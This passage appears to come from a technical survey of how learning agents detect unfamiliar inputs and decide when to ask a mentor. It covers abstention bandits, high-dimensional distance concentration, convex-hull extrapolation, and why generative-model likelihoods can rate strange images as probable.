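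Caution can't solve every case, however. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T from the origin, where committing earns either 1 every time or 1 − L·T every time. The agent can find out which is true only by committing. If it ever commits, it may lose about L·T in one step, and if it never does, it may miss a total reward of T. Whatever it does, its regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two cases.

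Their algorithm therefore experiments only within a trusted region, a ball around the origin with radius ln T, and abstains everywhere else. It divides the ball into cubes with side length T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps an average of the rewards in each. The agent commits in a cube until the average is so low that neither noise nor variation within the cube could explain it. From then on, it abstains there.

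For a million steps, the radius is about 13.8, so a single experiment can cause a loss of almost 14 times L. Liaw and Plaut treat such losses as bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledge that in their model, any given loss stops being catastrophic if T is large enough, so their notion of irreparable harm is weaker than the one that applies to a crash or a death.

With independent inputs from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

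(L + v) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P

where v measures the noise and P is the chance that an input falls outside the trusted region. The second term is the price of abstaining on remote inputs that might have been harmless. If the chance of a distance greater than r were 1/r, about 7% of the inputs in a run of a million steps would fall outside.

An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, because committing never earns more than 1. The first term is therefore useful only once it falls below T. If L + v is 1 and we ignore constants, that takes about 25 million steps in one dimension and about 10³⁹⁰ steps in ten dimensions.

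In high dimensions, this agent errs in the opposite direction from the one with a mentor. For ten dimensions and a million steps, the trusted region contains about 6 × 10¹⁶ cubes. Unless the inputs cluster, nearly every one lands in a cube the agent has never visited, and there the agent commits. It would hardly ever gather enough evidence to abstain inside the ball. When it has no nearby experience, it experiments where an agent with a mentor would ask, as long as the input is not too far from the origin.

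### Which limits are known to be tight

The regret and query bounds for these algorithms are upper limits, so a better algorithm might have less regret or need fewer queries. Matching lower limits exist for a simpler problem, the Lipschitz bandit. At every step, a learner picks a point in a d-dimensional cube and sees a noisy payoff for that point only. Here d is the dimension of the space, not the VC dimension. The expected payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance between points.

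*Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) gives an algorithm whose regret grows as T^((d+1)/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors.

 

The exponent can't be improved. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) proves a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every strategy, and *A conversion theorem and minimax optimality for continuum contextual bandits* (2024) reports that the algorithms' regret grows at a near-optimal rate in T and depends exponentially on the dimension.

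A small area of better payoffs gets harder to find as the input dimension d grows. Let the Lipschitz constant L be 1, and suppose the payoff is the same everywhere except on one bump of height h. The bump is only about h wide, so it could be in roughly (1/h)ᵈ places. Telling the bump apart from noise takes about 1/h² tries in each place. If h is T^(−1/(d+2)), searching everywhere would use up all T steps. A learner that misses the bump loses h at each step, which adds up to T^((d+1)/(d+2)) over T steps.

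In Liaw and Plaut's problem, the agent sees an input before it chooses. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, extends the upper bound to this setting, with d as the covering dimension of the inputs and actions together. Two discrete actions add nothing to that dimension, so d equals n and the exponent matches Liaw and Plaut's. They do not prove a matching lower bound for their model, but they don't expect to remove the dependence on dimension entirely. They suggest that low intrinsic dimension or sharing information between neighbouring cubes could improve the rate.

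The bandit limits don't apply to agents with mentors, because a mentor's answer reveals the right action without noise and a known class of policies lets the agent draw conclusions about distant inputs. Neither paper on mentors proves that the query exponent must approach 1 as n grows when the VC dimension is finite. In one dimension, the general algorithm makes about T^(3/4) random checks, while the bucket algorithm's regret can approach zero with any query exponent above 1/2, provided that the mentor's policy has a limited number of segments.

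## Why distances separate new from familiar poorly in high dimension

The guarantees for agents with mentors assume that the agent knows exactly how far each input is from the stored inputs. But even exact distances become less useful for separating new inputs from familiar ones as the number of dimensions grows. When inputs vary in many independent ways, almost all pairs are about equally far apart, and an unfamiliar input may be hardly farther from its nearest stored input than a familiar input is. Mathematicians call this effect distance concentration.

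### Ten thousand independent coordinates

Suppose each input is a list of n independent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). In each coordinate, the difference between two inputs has variance 2, and the square of that difference has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding the squared differences over all n coordinates gives a squared distance with mean 2n and standard deviation √(8n).

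With n = 10,000, the squared distance is 20,000, give or take 283, so the distance is about 141, give or take 1. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) plots 10,000 such distances. With 300 coordinates, most are around 25 and none is below 20. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) shows that if the coordinates are independent and follow the same distribution, the spread of the distances relative to their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

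Moving only one coordinate of a new input by t standard deviations adds t², on average, to its squared distance from a stored input. To raise the squared distance by two of its own standard deviations, t² must be about 566, so the coordinate has to move by about 24 standard deviations. A much smaller move would be obvious from that coordinate alone, since a value seven standard deviations from the mean turns up less than once in a hundred billion draws.

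| Dimensions | Squared distance | Spread relative to the mean | Shift needed in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 ± 9 | 45% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 200 ± 28 | 14% | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 ± 283 | 1.4% | 24 |
| 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 ± 2,896 | 0.14% | 76 |

In 10,000 dimensions, a shift of 0.24 standard deviations in every coordinate raises the squared distance as much as a shift of 24 standard deviations in a single coordinate. For the same reason, a slight change in an image's exposure can add more to the distance between pixel values than a nodule does.

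Comparing an input with its nearest stored case instead of a random one helps surprisingly little. In a store of a billion such inputs, the nearest is typically about 136 away and the farthest about 147. The distance to the nearest case varies by only about half a unit from one familiar input to the next. With a threshold of 134, the agent would ask about practically every input, and with a threshold of 138, about practically none. Tuning the threshold very precisely could give any query rate in between, but the agent would then mostly ask about inputs whose coordinates happen to be slightly larger than usual overall. A single coordinate would still have to move by about 17 standard deviations to raise the distance to the nearest case by two of that distance's standard deviations.

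Other common measures of distance have the same problem. *DEFUSE* (2026), which presents a defence against hidden triggers planted in image-recognition networks, advises against comparing generated images by Euclidean distance or the sum of absolute differences, because both concentrate. It compares features from a trained network instead. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the sum of absolute differences is about 11,284, give or take 85, so one coordinate would have to move by about 170 of its own standard deviations to stand out.

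Many systems instead compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. Lopez Fune shows that independent vectors centred on zero become almost perpendicular as the dimension grows. With 10,000 dimensions, their cosine is 0, give or take 0.01. Both distances and cosines lost contrast as the dimension grew in tests on sets of 500 artificial points, drawn from seven kinds of distribution in up to 10,000 dimensions.

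### The theorem on nearest and farthest points

The classic result is from database research. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, consider a fixed number of stored points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a query point chosen independently of them. Write D for the distance between the query and a stored point, and let p be any positive constant. Suppose that as n grows,

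Var(Dᵖ) / (E[Dᵖ])² → 0

where E is the mean and Var the variance. Then, for every ε > 0, the probability that the farthest stored point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest tends to 1.

For the normally distributed inputs and p = 2, the ratio is 8n/(2n)² = 2/n, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the condition holds. The proof divides each Dᵖ by its mean, which gives a quantity with mean 1 and a variance that approaches 0. This quantity therefore approaches 1 for each stored point. Because the number of points is fixed, it does so for all of them together, including the nearest and the farthest, so the ratio of their distances also approaches 1.

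Distances can concentrate even when all the coordinates are correlated. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which each coordinate equals half the previous one plus a new random number, and each random number has a wider range than the one before it. The condition for concentration fails when all coordinates are copies of one another, because the points then lie on a line, no matter how many coordinates they have.

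The theorem covers only the limit, so it doesn't establish how many dimensions are too many. In simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, Beyer and colleagues found that the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only about four times as far in 20 dimensions. That still leaves some contrast between near and far points at 20 dimensions.

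This also depends on the number of stored points staying fixed as dimension grows. Near neighbours could stay meaningful if the number of points grew fast enough. When each of n coordinates is a coin flip between 0 and 1, Beyer and colleagues say this happens as the number of points gets close to 2ⁿ. For 100 coordinates, that is about 10³⁰ points, so the agent faces the same exponential growth as when it tries to cover the space with questions.

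### A neighbourhood almost as wide as the space

Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, illustrate the problem with 50,000 points spread uniformly over a cube of side 1 in 2,048 dimensions. They ask how large a smaller cube has to be to reach the tenth-nearest point. To contain ten points on average, it must take up 10/50,000 of the volume, or 0.02%. In one dimension, that is an interval of length 0.0002. In 2,048 dimensions, the side s must satisfy s²⁰⁴⁸ = 0.0002, which gives

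s = 0.0002^(1/2048) ≈ 0.9958

The ten nearest points therefore come from a region that spans almost the full range of every coordinate. Collecting more data barely helps, since the side would still be 0.990 with 100,000 times as many points. These figures are a best case because they assume that the smaller cube lies entirely inside the larger one. Around a randomly placed input, much of the smaller cube would stick out, so its side would have to be about 1.9.

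The number 0.9958 also turns up in their analysis of a detector that flags an input when its k-th nearest training input is far away. That distance gives an estimate of how densely the training inputs fill the surrounding region. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the estimated difference in density between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is at least the true difference minus an error of the order of

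(k/N)^(1/n) + 1/√k

where N is the number of training inputs. With k = 10, N = 50,000 and n = 2,048, the first term is 0.9958, and it falls extremely slowly as N grows. This is a guarantee that becomes useless in high dimension, not a proof that the detector fails. Ghosal and colleagues respond by training the network to rely on a small subset of its features.

### Ordinary inputs outside the convex hull

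An agent could check whether a new input lies between familiar ones instead of measuring distance. The convex hull of the training inputs is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For nodule diameters, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest stored diameter. For points in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting inside the hull is called interpolation, and predicting outside it is called extrapolation. An agent using this test would act alone when interpolating and ask when extrapolating.

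With thousands of stored diameters, almost every new diameter falls between the smallest and the largest. In many dimensions, the convex hull of the training inputs takes the place of that interval. An input is outside the hull if some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same sum for every training input. There are so many possible weighted sums that almost every new input exceeds all the training inputs on at least one.

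*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread uniformly over an n-dimensional ball. As n grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the earlier points approaches 1 if there are more than 2^(n/2)/n earlier points, and 0 if there are fewer. For n = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

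They then tested three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 50,000 training images), CIFAR (small colour photographs, 50,000 training images) and ImageNet (a million training images). They first reduced each image to at most 147 numbers, either by taking a patch from the centre or by blurring and shrinking the image. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they used more numbers, and became negligible long before they reached the full image.

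Using a trained network's features didn't solve the problem. The network turned each image into 512 numbers, and the researchers picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. The table gives the share of test images that fell inside the hull.

| Collection | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The test images come from the same source as the training images, and good networks classify most of them correctly. An agent that asked whenever an input was outside the hull would ask about almost every image, and nearly all its queries would be false alarms. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes the same problem for models that predict how atoms behave, where the hull test marks most points in a high-dimensional space as out-of-distribution.

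Checking whether a new point lies inside the hull of familiar points can fail even when the data have low intrinsic dimension. The points on a circle vary in only one way, but a new point on the circle is never inside the hull of the others, because the hull's edges run straight between them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses this example to explain why a learner may have to extrapolate even when the source of the data hasn't changed. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data on a winding one-dimensional curve and found that the number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the hull depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve, not on the curve's own dimension.

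The hull can also contain unfamiliar inputs. Superimposing two patients' X-rays at half strength gives an image halfway between them, so it lies inside the hull, although no doctor has seen a patient whose X-ray looked like that. An agent that treated every input inside the hull as familiar would act on this image without asking.

Measuring how far an input is from the convex hull of the training set might be more useful than only checking whether it is inside. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull, but not extremely far from it. For CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while the average distance between two training images was 4,838 units. Random points would be much farther from the hull. Yousefzadeh suggests that this geometry could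 help detect unfamiliar inputs, but also warns that changing the background behind a cat can move an image a long way in pixel space.

Another option is to allow negative weights, which extends the hull to the whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the training inputs, called the affine hull. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) reserves the term hyperpolation for inputs outside this larger set. Deferring whenever an input falls outside the affine hull also tends to mean deferring on nearly every input or on none. The 50,000 CIFAR images would normally span all 3,072 dimensions of their pixel space, so no image of that size could be outside. With 50,000 X-rays of a million pixels each, the random noise in a new image would almost certainly put it outside.

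### Data with clusters or shared structure

Real inputs are not lists of independent random numbers, and Beyer and colleagues pointed out that near neighbours remain meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the query falls into one of them. Suppose the 10,000-dimensional inputs form clusters whose centres are spread out as before, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate within each cluster. Two inputs from the same cluster are then about 14 apart, and two from different clusters about 142. With a threshold of 50, the agent acts alone in clusters it knows and asks about the first input from each new cluster, as intended.

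The same problem occurs within a cluster, on a smaller scale. One coordinate must still move by 24 times its usual spread to raise the squared distance between two inputs by two standard deviations, and by about 480 times that spread to reach the threshold of 50. Clusters help the agent notice a new kind of input, but not a small but important change in a familiar kind.

Durrant and Kabán's *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* (2009) proved a converse of the 1999 theorem: if the ratio of variance to squared mean doesn't tend to zero, the distances don't concentrate, provided the sample is large enough. The paper applied this to data in which a few hidden factors influence many measurements, each with independent noise. In such data, distances stay spread out as long as the number of measurements that reflect the hidden factors grows in proportion to the total.

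How spread out the distances stay depends on the proportion of measurements that share a common factor. Suppose one normally distributed factor contributes as much variance as the noise to every measurement it affects. By Durrant and Kabán's formula, as the number of measurements grows, the standard deviation of the squared distance levels off at 71% of its mean if the factor affects all the measurements, 13% if it affects one in ten, and 1.4% if it affects one in a hundred. Adding irrelevant measurements lowers this proportion, so it can ruin a distance that worked well before.

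Durrant and Kabán also compared distances in real data sets. In a cancer data set with 9,857 gene measurements per sample, for every sample, at least half of the others were no more than 1.3 times as far away as its nearest neighbour. Distances between text documents were much more spread out, even in a collection with 13,649 dimensions, so a large number of dimensions doesn't by itself make distances useless.

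The same is true of the internal vectors of some trained networks. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) looked for unfamiliar objects, such as animals, in road scenes, using networks that assign a category to every part of an image. They scored the novelty of each part by the average distance from its feature vector to the three nearest of 100,000 stored vectors. The distances did not collapse to a single value. On one set of road photographs, with a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, this score wrongly flagged about 18% of the familiar pixels when used with the best of four small networks. A score based on the same network's outputs wrongly flagged 28%.

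Galesso and colleagues compared two types of network, both with feature vectors of 384 numbers. Detection improved greatly for one when they trained it with shorter vectors, but the other worked best at the original length. They conclude that high dimension harms these detectors, though not catastrophically. Their method was also comparatively poor at finding very small objects, partly because each feature vector describes a fairly large patch of the image.

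Near-neighbour search succeeds in practice with vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for instance in web search. Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) investigate why in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*. They call a search stable if the ratio between the farthest and nearest distances does not approach 1 as dimension grows. They prove that adding a large enough penalty to the distance of every item with the wrong attribute makes even an unstable search stable. The hospital procedure similarly considers only stored scans with the same action, which amounts to giving the rest an infinite penalty.

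Stability in this sense is not enough for an agent that must recognise unfamiliar inputs. The penalty separates matching items from mismatched ones, but the matching items can all be about equally far from the query. The agent could then identify which stored scans had the right action, but not whether any of them resembled the new one.

Distances can also mislead because of hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of a great many others without meaningfully resembling them. Nielsen and colleagues tested the internal vectors of five language models and generally found hubs, even in some cases where the distances had not concentrated. If the threshold is loose enough, a few stored hubs could lead an agent to act alone on many inputs that have little to do with them.

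## Why a probability model can rate strange inputs as likely

An agent can also judge novelty by training a model on familiar inputs to estimate how probable an input is, rather than by comparing each new input with stored cases. It then queries its mentor whenever the model gives a new input a low probability. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. With photographs, however, such models often rate completely unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones.

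Any exact input has practically zero probability, so these models work with probability density, the probability per unit of volume around an input. If 2% of nodules measured between 6.0 and 6.1 mm, the density there would be about 0.2 per millimetre. The density a trained model gives an input is called the input's likelihood. Density must integrate to 1 over the whole space, so raising it for familiar inputs should lower it elsewhere.

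### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a reversible network that turns each image into a list of numbers meant to follow a standard normal distribution, which makes the image's density easy to calculate. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it SVHN, photographs of house numbers in the same format.

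They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits it takes to encode one of an image's 3,072 values. Fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 values, that difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density is 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high for the house numbers.

A model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST). The same effect appeared in two other kinds of model, and stopping the training early didn't prevent it. But it occurred in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

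*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports results for another flow as AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. When lower likelihood was treated as a sign of novelty, the flow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, scored 0.026 on house numbers. An agent that used this flow with a likelihood cutoff set to ask about 5% of the photographs would ask about fewer than 3% of the house numbers.

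### High density where almost nothing falls

A simple case shows how an input can have a very high density and still be extremely unusual. Suppose familiar inputs are lists of n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The log density of an input x is then a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is highest at the centre, where all the numbers are 0. But the squared length of a sample is a sum of n squares that average 1 each, so it is about n, give or take √(2n). The log density at the centre therefore exceeds that of a typical sample by about

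n/2

For an image of 3,072 numbers, this is 1,536, which makes the density at the centre about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high as at a typical sample. Yet samples lie about 55.4 from the centre, give or take 0.7, and the chance that one lands within half that distance is below 10⁻⁴²⁴. The region near the centre has so little volume that it holds almost no probability, despite its high density.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a normal distribution centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples never resemble it. The model trained on clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any image tested, although it never generated one. An agent that asked for help only when the density was low might act alone on a blank X-ray from a broken scanner.

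The normal distribution is only an analogy for what happens inside a flow. In Glow, the house numbers landed slightly farther from the centre than the photographs did. Their higher likelihood came from the term that corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses space around each image. But flows that stretch space equally everywhere failed too. The failure doesn't require a deep network either, since a plain normal distribution fitted to the pixels scored an AUROC of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and house numbers in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020).

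### Testing for typical inputs

If an unusually high density is also suspicious, the agent can check whether an input's density is about as high as that of most familiar inputs. Let H be the entropy of the distribution, which is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. For single inputs, the typical set contains every x with

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. For the standard normal distribution, this becomes |‖x‖² − n| ≤ 2ε, a thin shell around the centre. The shell contains nearly all samples but not the centre itself.

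Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for a batch of M inputs:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training inputs.
2. Average −log p(x) over the batch and take the absolute difference from H as the novelty score.
3. Compute the same score for many random batches of M familiar inputs that were not used in training, and set the threshold so that 99% of these scores fall below it.
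4. Flag the new batch if its score exceeds the threshold.

The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged.

| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | Letters (NotMNIST) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

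The test worked well on the original failure when it used batches of ten. In the last row, PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, gave letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, so larger batches didn't help. Glow trained on faces had the same problem with CIFAR-10 photographs.

An agent usually has to decide about one input at a time. In the normal distribution with n = 3,072, log densities vary by only about 39 and the centre is 1,536 above the average, so an input at the centre could be recognised as unusual on its own. Real photographs range from empty skies to busy streets, so their likelihoods vary much more and overlap with those of unfamiliar images. Averaging over a batch reduces this variation. A hospital could use batch averages to notice that a new scanner had changed all its images, but not that one patient in ten was unusual.

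Wang and colleagues flagged single images whose likelihood was too high or too low. With a pixel-by-pixel model trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it on faces from 0.88 to 0.77. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large gains from the typicality test with single images, but its unfamiliar inputs were house numbers and blank images, which are comparatively easy to tell from ordinary photographs.

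### Competing explanations

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, blame the lower entropy of simpler images. If unfamiliar inputs come from a distribution Q, their average log likelihood under a model p is

−KL(Q‖p) − H(Q)

where KL(Q‖p), which is never negative, measures how much Q differs from the model. The difference lowers the likelihood, but low entropy raises it. Suppose p is the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions and Q has half its spread in every coordinate. The KL term costs the unfamiliar inputs 977, but their entropy is 2,129 lower, so their average log likelihood is 1,152 higher than that of familiar inputs. This happens even though the model is perfect.

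Entropy also explains why the failure goes only one way, and Kim and Yoon's experiments support this explanation. Adding faint noise to the house numbers, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, raised the AUROC from near 0 to nearly 1. They then replaced every image with pure noise, using stronger noise for images that a separate network rated as less similar to familiar ones. The flow's likelihoods still separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.994. The separate network's similarity score alone achieved 0.995, so the flow was mainly responding to the amount of noise.

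*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) points to the prior, the simple distribution onto which a model maps its data. A normal distribution has one peak, whereas clothing images form clusters such as trousers and sneakers. A continuous, reversible mapping can't split one peak into separate clusters, so it leaves regions of high density between them. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, unfamiliar points in the gap had an average log likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of familiar points. With a two-peaked prior, the average for those unfamiliar points fell to −40.11.

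The prior can't be the whole explanation, though. Kamoi and Kobayashi still found the failure when they trained a one-peaked model on a single kind of clothing, where there were no clusters to separate. PixelCNN also fails, and it has no such prior.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to errors in the model. If house numbers never occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, their true density is zero, and a model that assigns them a high density must be wrong. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that this may be part of the problem, since if the two kinds of image never overlapped, KL(Q‖p) would be infinite for a perfect model.

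But correcting the model's errors might not make low density a good test. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) compared unfamiliar images with images generated by the model. A model's density is exactly right for its own samples, yet a flow trained on images of clothing gave its samples notably lower likelihoods than it gave handwritten digits.

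Kamkari and colleagues explain how the digits can have such high likelihoods even though the model never generates them. Probability is roughly density times volume, so a region can have a high density but almost no probability if its volume is tiny. In their three-dimensional example, most samples come from a component that spreads a distance σ in two directions and only ε in the third. A small share δ comes from a distant component that spreads σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density at the centre of the rare component is higher than at the centre of the common one whenever ε is less than about σδ. If σ is 1, δ is one in a million and ε is one in ten million, the density is ten times as high at the rare component's centre, although only one sample in a million comes from that component.

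This fits the one-way pattern, because simple images vary in fewer ways and so occupy less volume. It is also compatible with the entropy explanation, since a distribution confined to a small volume has low entropy. It doesn't explain why the model puts high density on house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that flows respond mainly to patterns among neighbouring pixels, which very different images can share.

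They tested their explanation by estimating the number of directions in which the model's density spreads out around each input. Their detector flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but the number of directions is small. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.06 to 0.94, but only from 0.39 to 0.66 on faces. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false alarm rate, and a designer without unfamiliar examples wouldn't know which pair to choose.

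### Density depends on the coordinates

Even with a perfect model and only one dimension, the ranking of inputs by density depends on how one records them. Suppose the density of nodule diameters is 0.05 per millimetre at 4 mm and 0.10 at 8 mm, so a 4 mm nodule looks more unusual than an 8 mm one. Recording the same nodules by volume reverses the ranking. Each extra millimetre of diameter adds about 25 cubic millimetres around 4 mm and about 100 around 8 mm. The densities become 0.002 and 0.001 per cubic millimetre, so the 8 mm nodule looks more unusual.

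In general, if a reversible function f re-encodes the inputs, the new density is

p(x) / |det J(x)|

where |det J(x)| is the factor by which f stretches volume around x. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that under mild conditions, some continuous, reversible encoding produces any ranking one likes. One could, for example, replace each diameter with its percentile. Every nodule would then have the same density, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test could tell any of them apart. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar input without changing the distribution as a whole.

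Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on the encoding, since a reversible encoding loses no information. The encoding matters even if nobody chooses it to mislead a detector, because pixel values already depend on the camera, its processing and how much someone shrank the image, and nobody made these choices to put unusual cases at low density. Distances also depend on the encoding, but local generalization at least provides a requirement for a good encoding, that nearby inputs have similarly safe actions, while low density provides none.

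Re-encoding the inputs doesn't change the probability of a whole region, but someone has to choose the regions. Zhang and colleagues prove that without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter, no method can guarantee better results than chance.

### Repairs and where they stand

A likelihood ratio makes such an assumption explicit. It divides the density under the model of familiar inputs by the density under a reference model r, such as one trained on a wide range of images. Re-encoding changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that entropy also cancels out, because the average log ratio over unfamiliar inputs is

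KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p)

Complexity corrections work similarly, with an image compressor as the reference. If an image compresses into a small file, the detector discounts its high likelihood.

Kim and Yoon compared these repairs on the same flow. The table shows AUROC, with the familiar images named first.

| Novelty score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | House numbers, CIFAR-10 | Digits, clothing |
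|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

All three repairs help with the famous failure, but each does worse than chance on another pair. Kamkari and colleagues also found that ratios and complexity corrections lost accuracy where plain likelihood had worked, and they suspect that researchers tuned these methods to the well-known failures. Ratios can be fragile even on a single pair. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), the AUROC of one version on house numbers fell from 0.995 to 0.312 as image brightness rose from a fifth of normal to nearly twice normal.

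Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, generate far better pictures than the older flows, but their likelihoods fail in the same way. In Kamkari and colleagues' tests, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.064 on house numbers. Many detectors therefore use reconstruction error instead. They add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original.

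Reconstruction error can also be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows this with familiar inputs on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar ones halfway between them. When there is too much noise to tell which sheet an input came from, the best guess is the average of the two possibilities. That average is close to the unfamiliar inputs, so the model reconstructs them better than the familiar ones.

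Javid and colleagues combine reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal values respond to small changes in the input. Over 12 pairs of image collections, the average AUROC was 0.584 for diffusion likelihood, 0.701 for typicality, 0.817 for the best-known reconstruction method and 0.897 for the combined method. The combined method reached 0.986 on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, which largely solves that failure. But it scored only 0.544 on faces when the familiar data was CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories.

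Other recent work applies density models to a network's learned features instead of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that likelihood detects unfamiliar images well in this setting if the features group images by meaning. Even then, a more accurate density model isn't necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the features of ImageNet photographs, then deliberately worsened the fit in steps by replacing the measured spread with an equal spread in every direction. Detection of unfamiliar images improved at every step.

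## How far low intrinsic dimension reduces the number of questions

The enormous question counts for images came from treating every arrangement of pixels as a possible input, but real X-rays fill only a tiny part of that space. If they vary in k independent ways, the number of balls of radius r needed to cover them grows as (1/r)ᵏ. The exponent is then k rather than the pixel count of a million, which is the main reason to hope that an agent could ask about unfamiliar inputs and still become independent.

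### Covering a curved surface

The usual model for such inputs is a manifold, a smooth shape that looks flat from close up. A curve is a manifold with k = 1 and the surface of a globe is one with k = 2. *Denoising data using convex relaxations* (2026) gives a compact form of the covering bound. Let V be the manifold's k-dimensional volume (length for a curve, area for a surface) and ωₖ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions. The covering number at radius r is then at most

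V · 3ᵏ / (ωₖ · rᵏ)

The manifold must be bounded, smooth and without edges, and r must be at most three quarters of its reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply or if two distant parts of it pass close to each other.

For a closed curve of length 10 with a reach of 0.2, the bound at r = 0.1 is 150 balls, whether the curve lies in a plane or in a million dimensions. The same bound applies to the packing number. An agent that asks whenever no earlier query lies within r of the new input therefore asks at most 150 questions about inputs on this curve, and it doesn't need to know k.

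To compare values of k, suppose the inputs fill a k-dimensional cube of side 1 and the agent asks once per cell.

| k | Cells of side 0.1 | Time at 50 answers a day | Cell side if the mentor answers a million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 5.5 years | 0.06 |
| 13 | 10¹³ | 550 million years | 0.35 |
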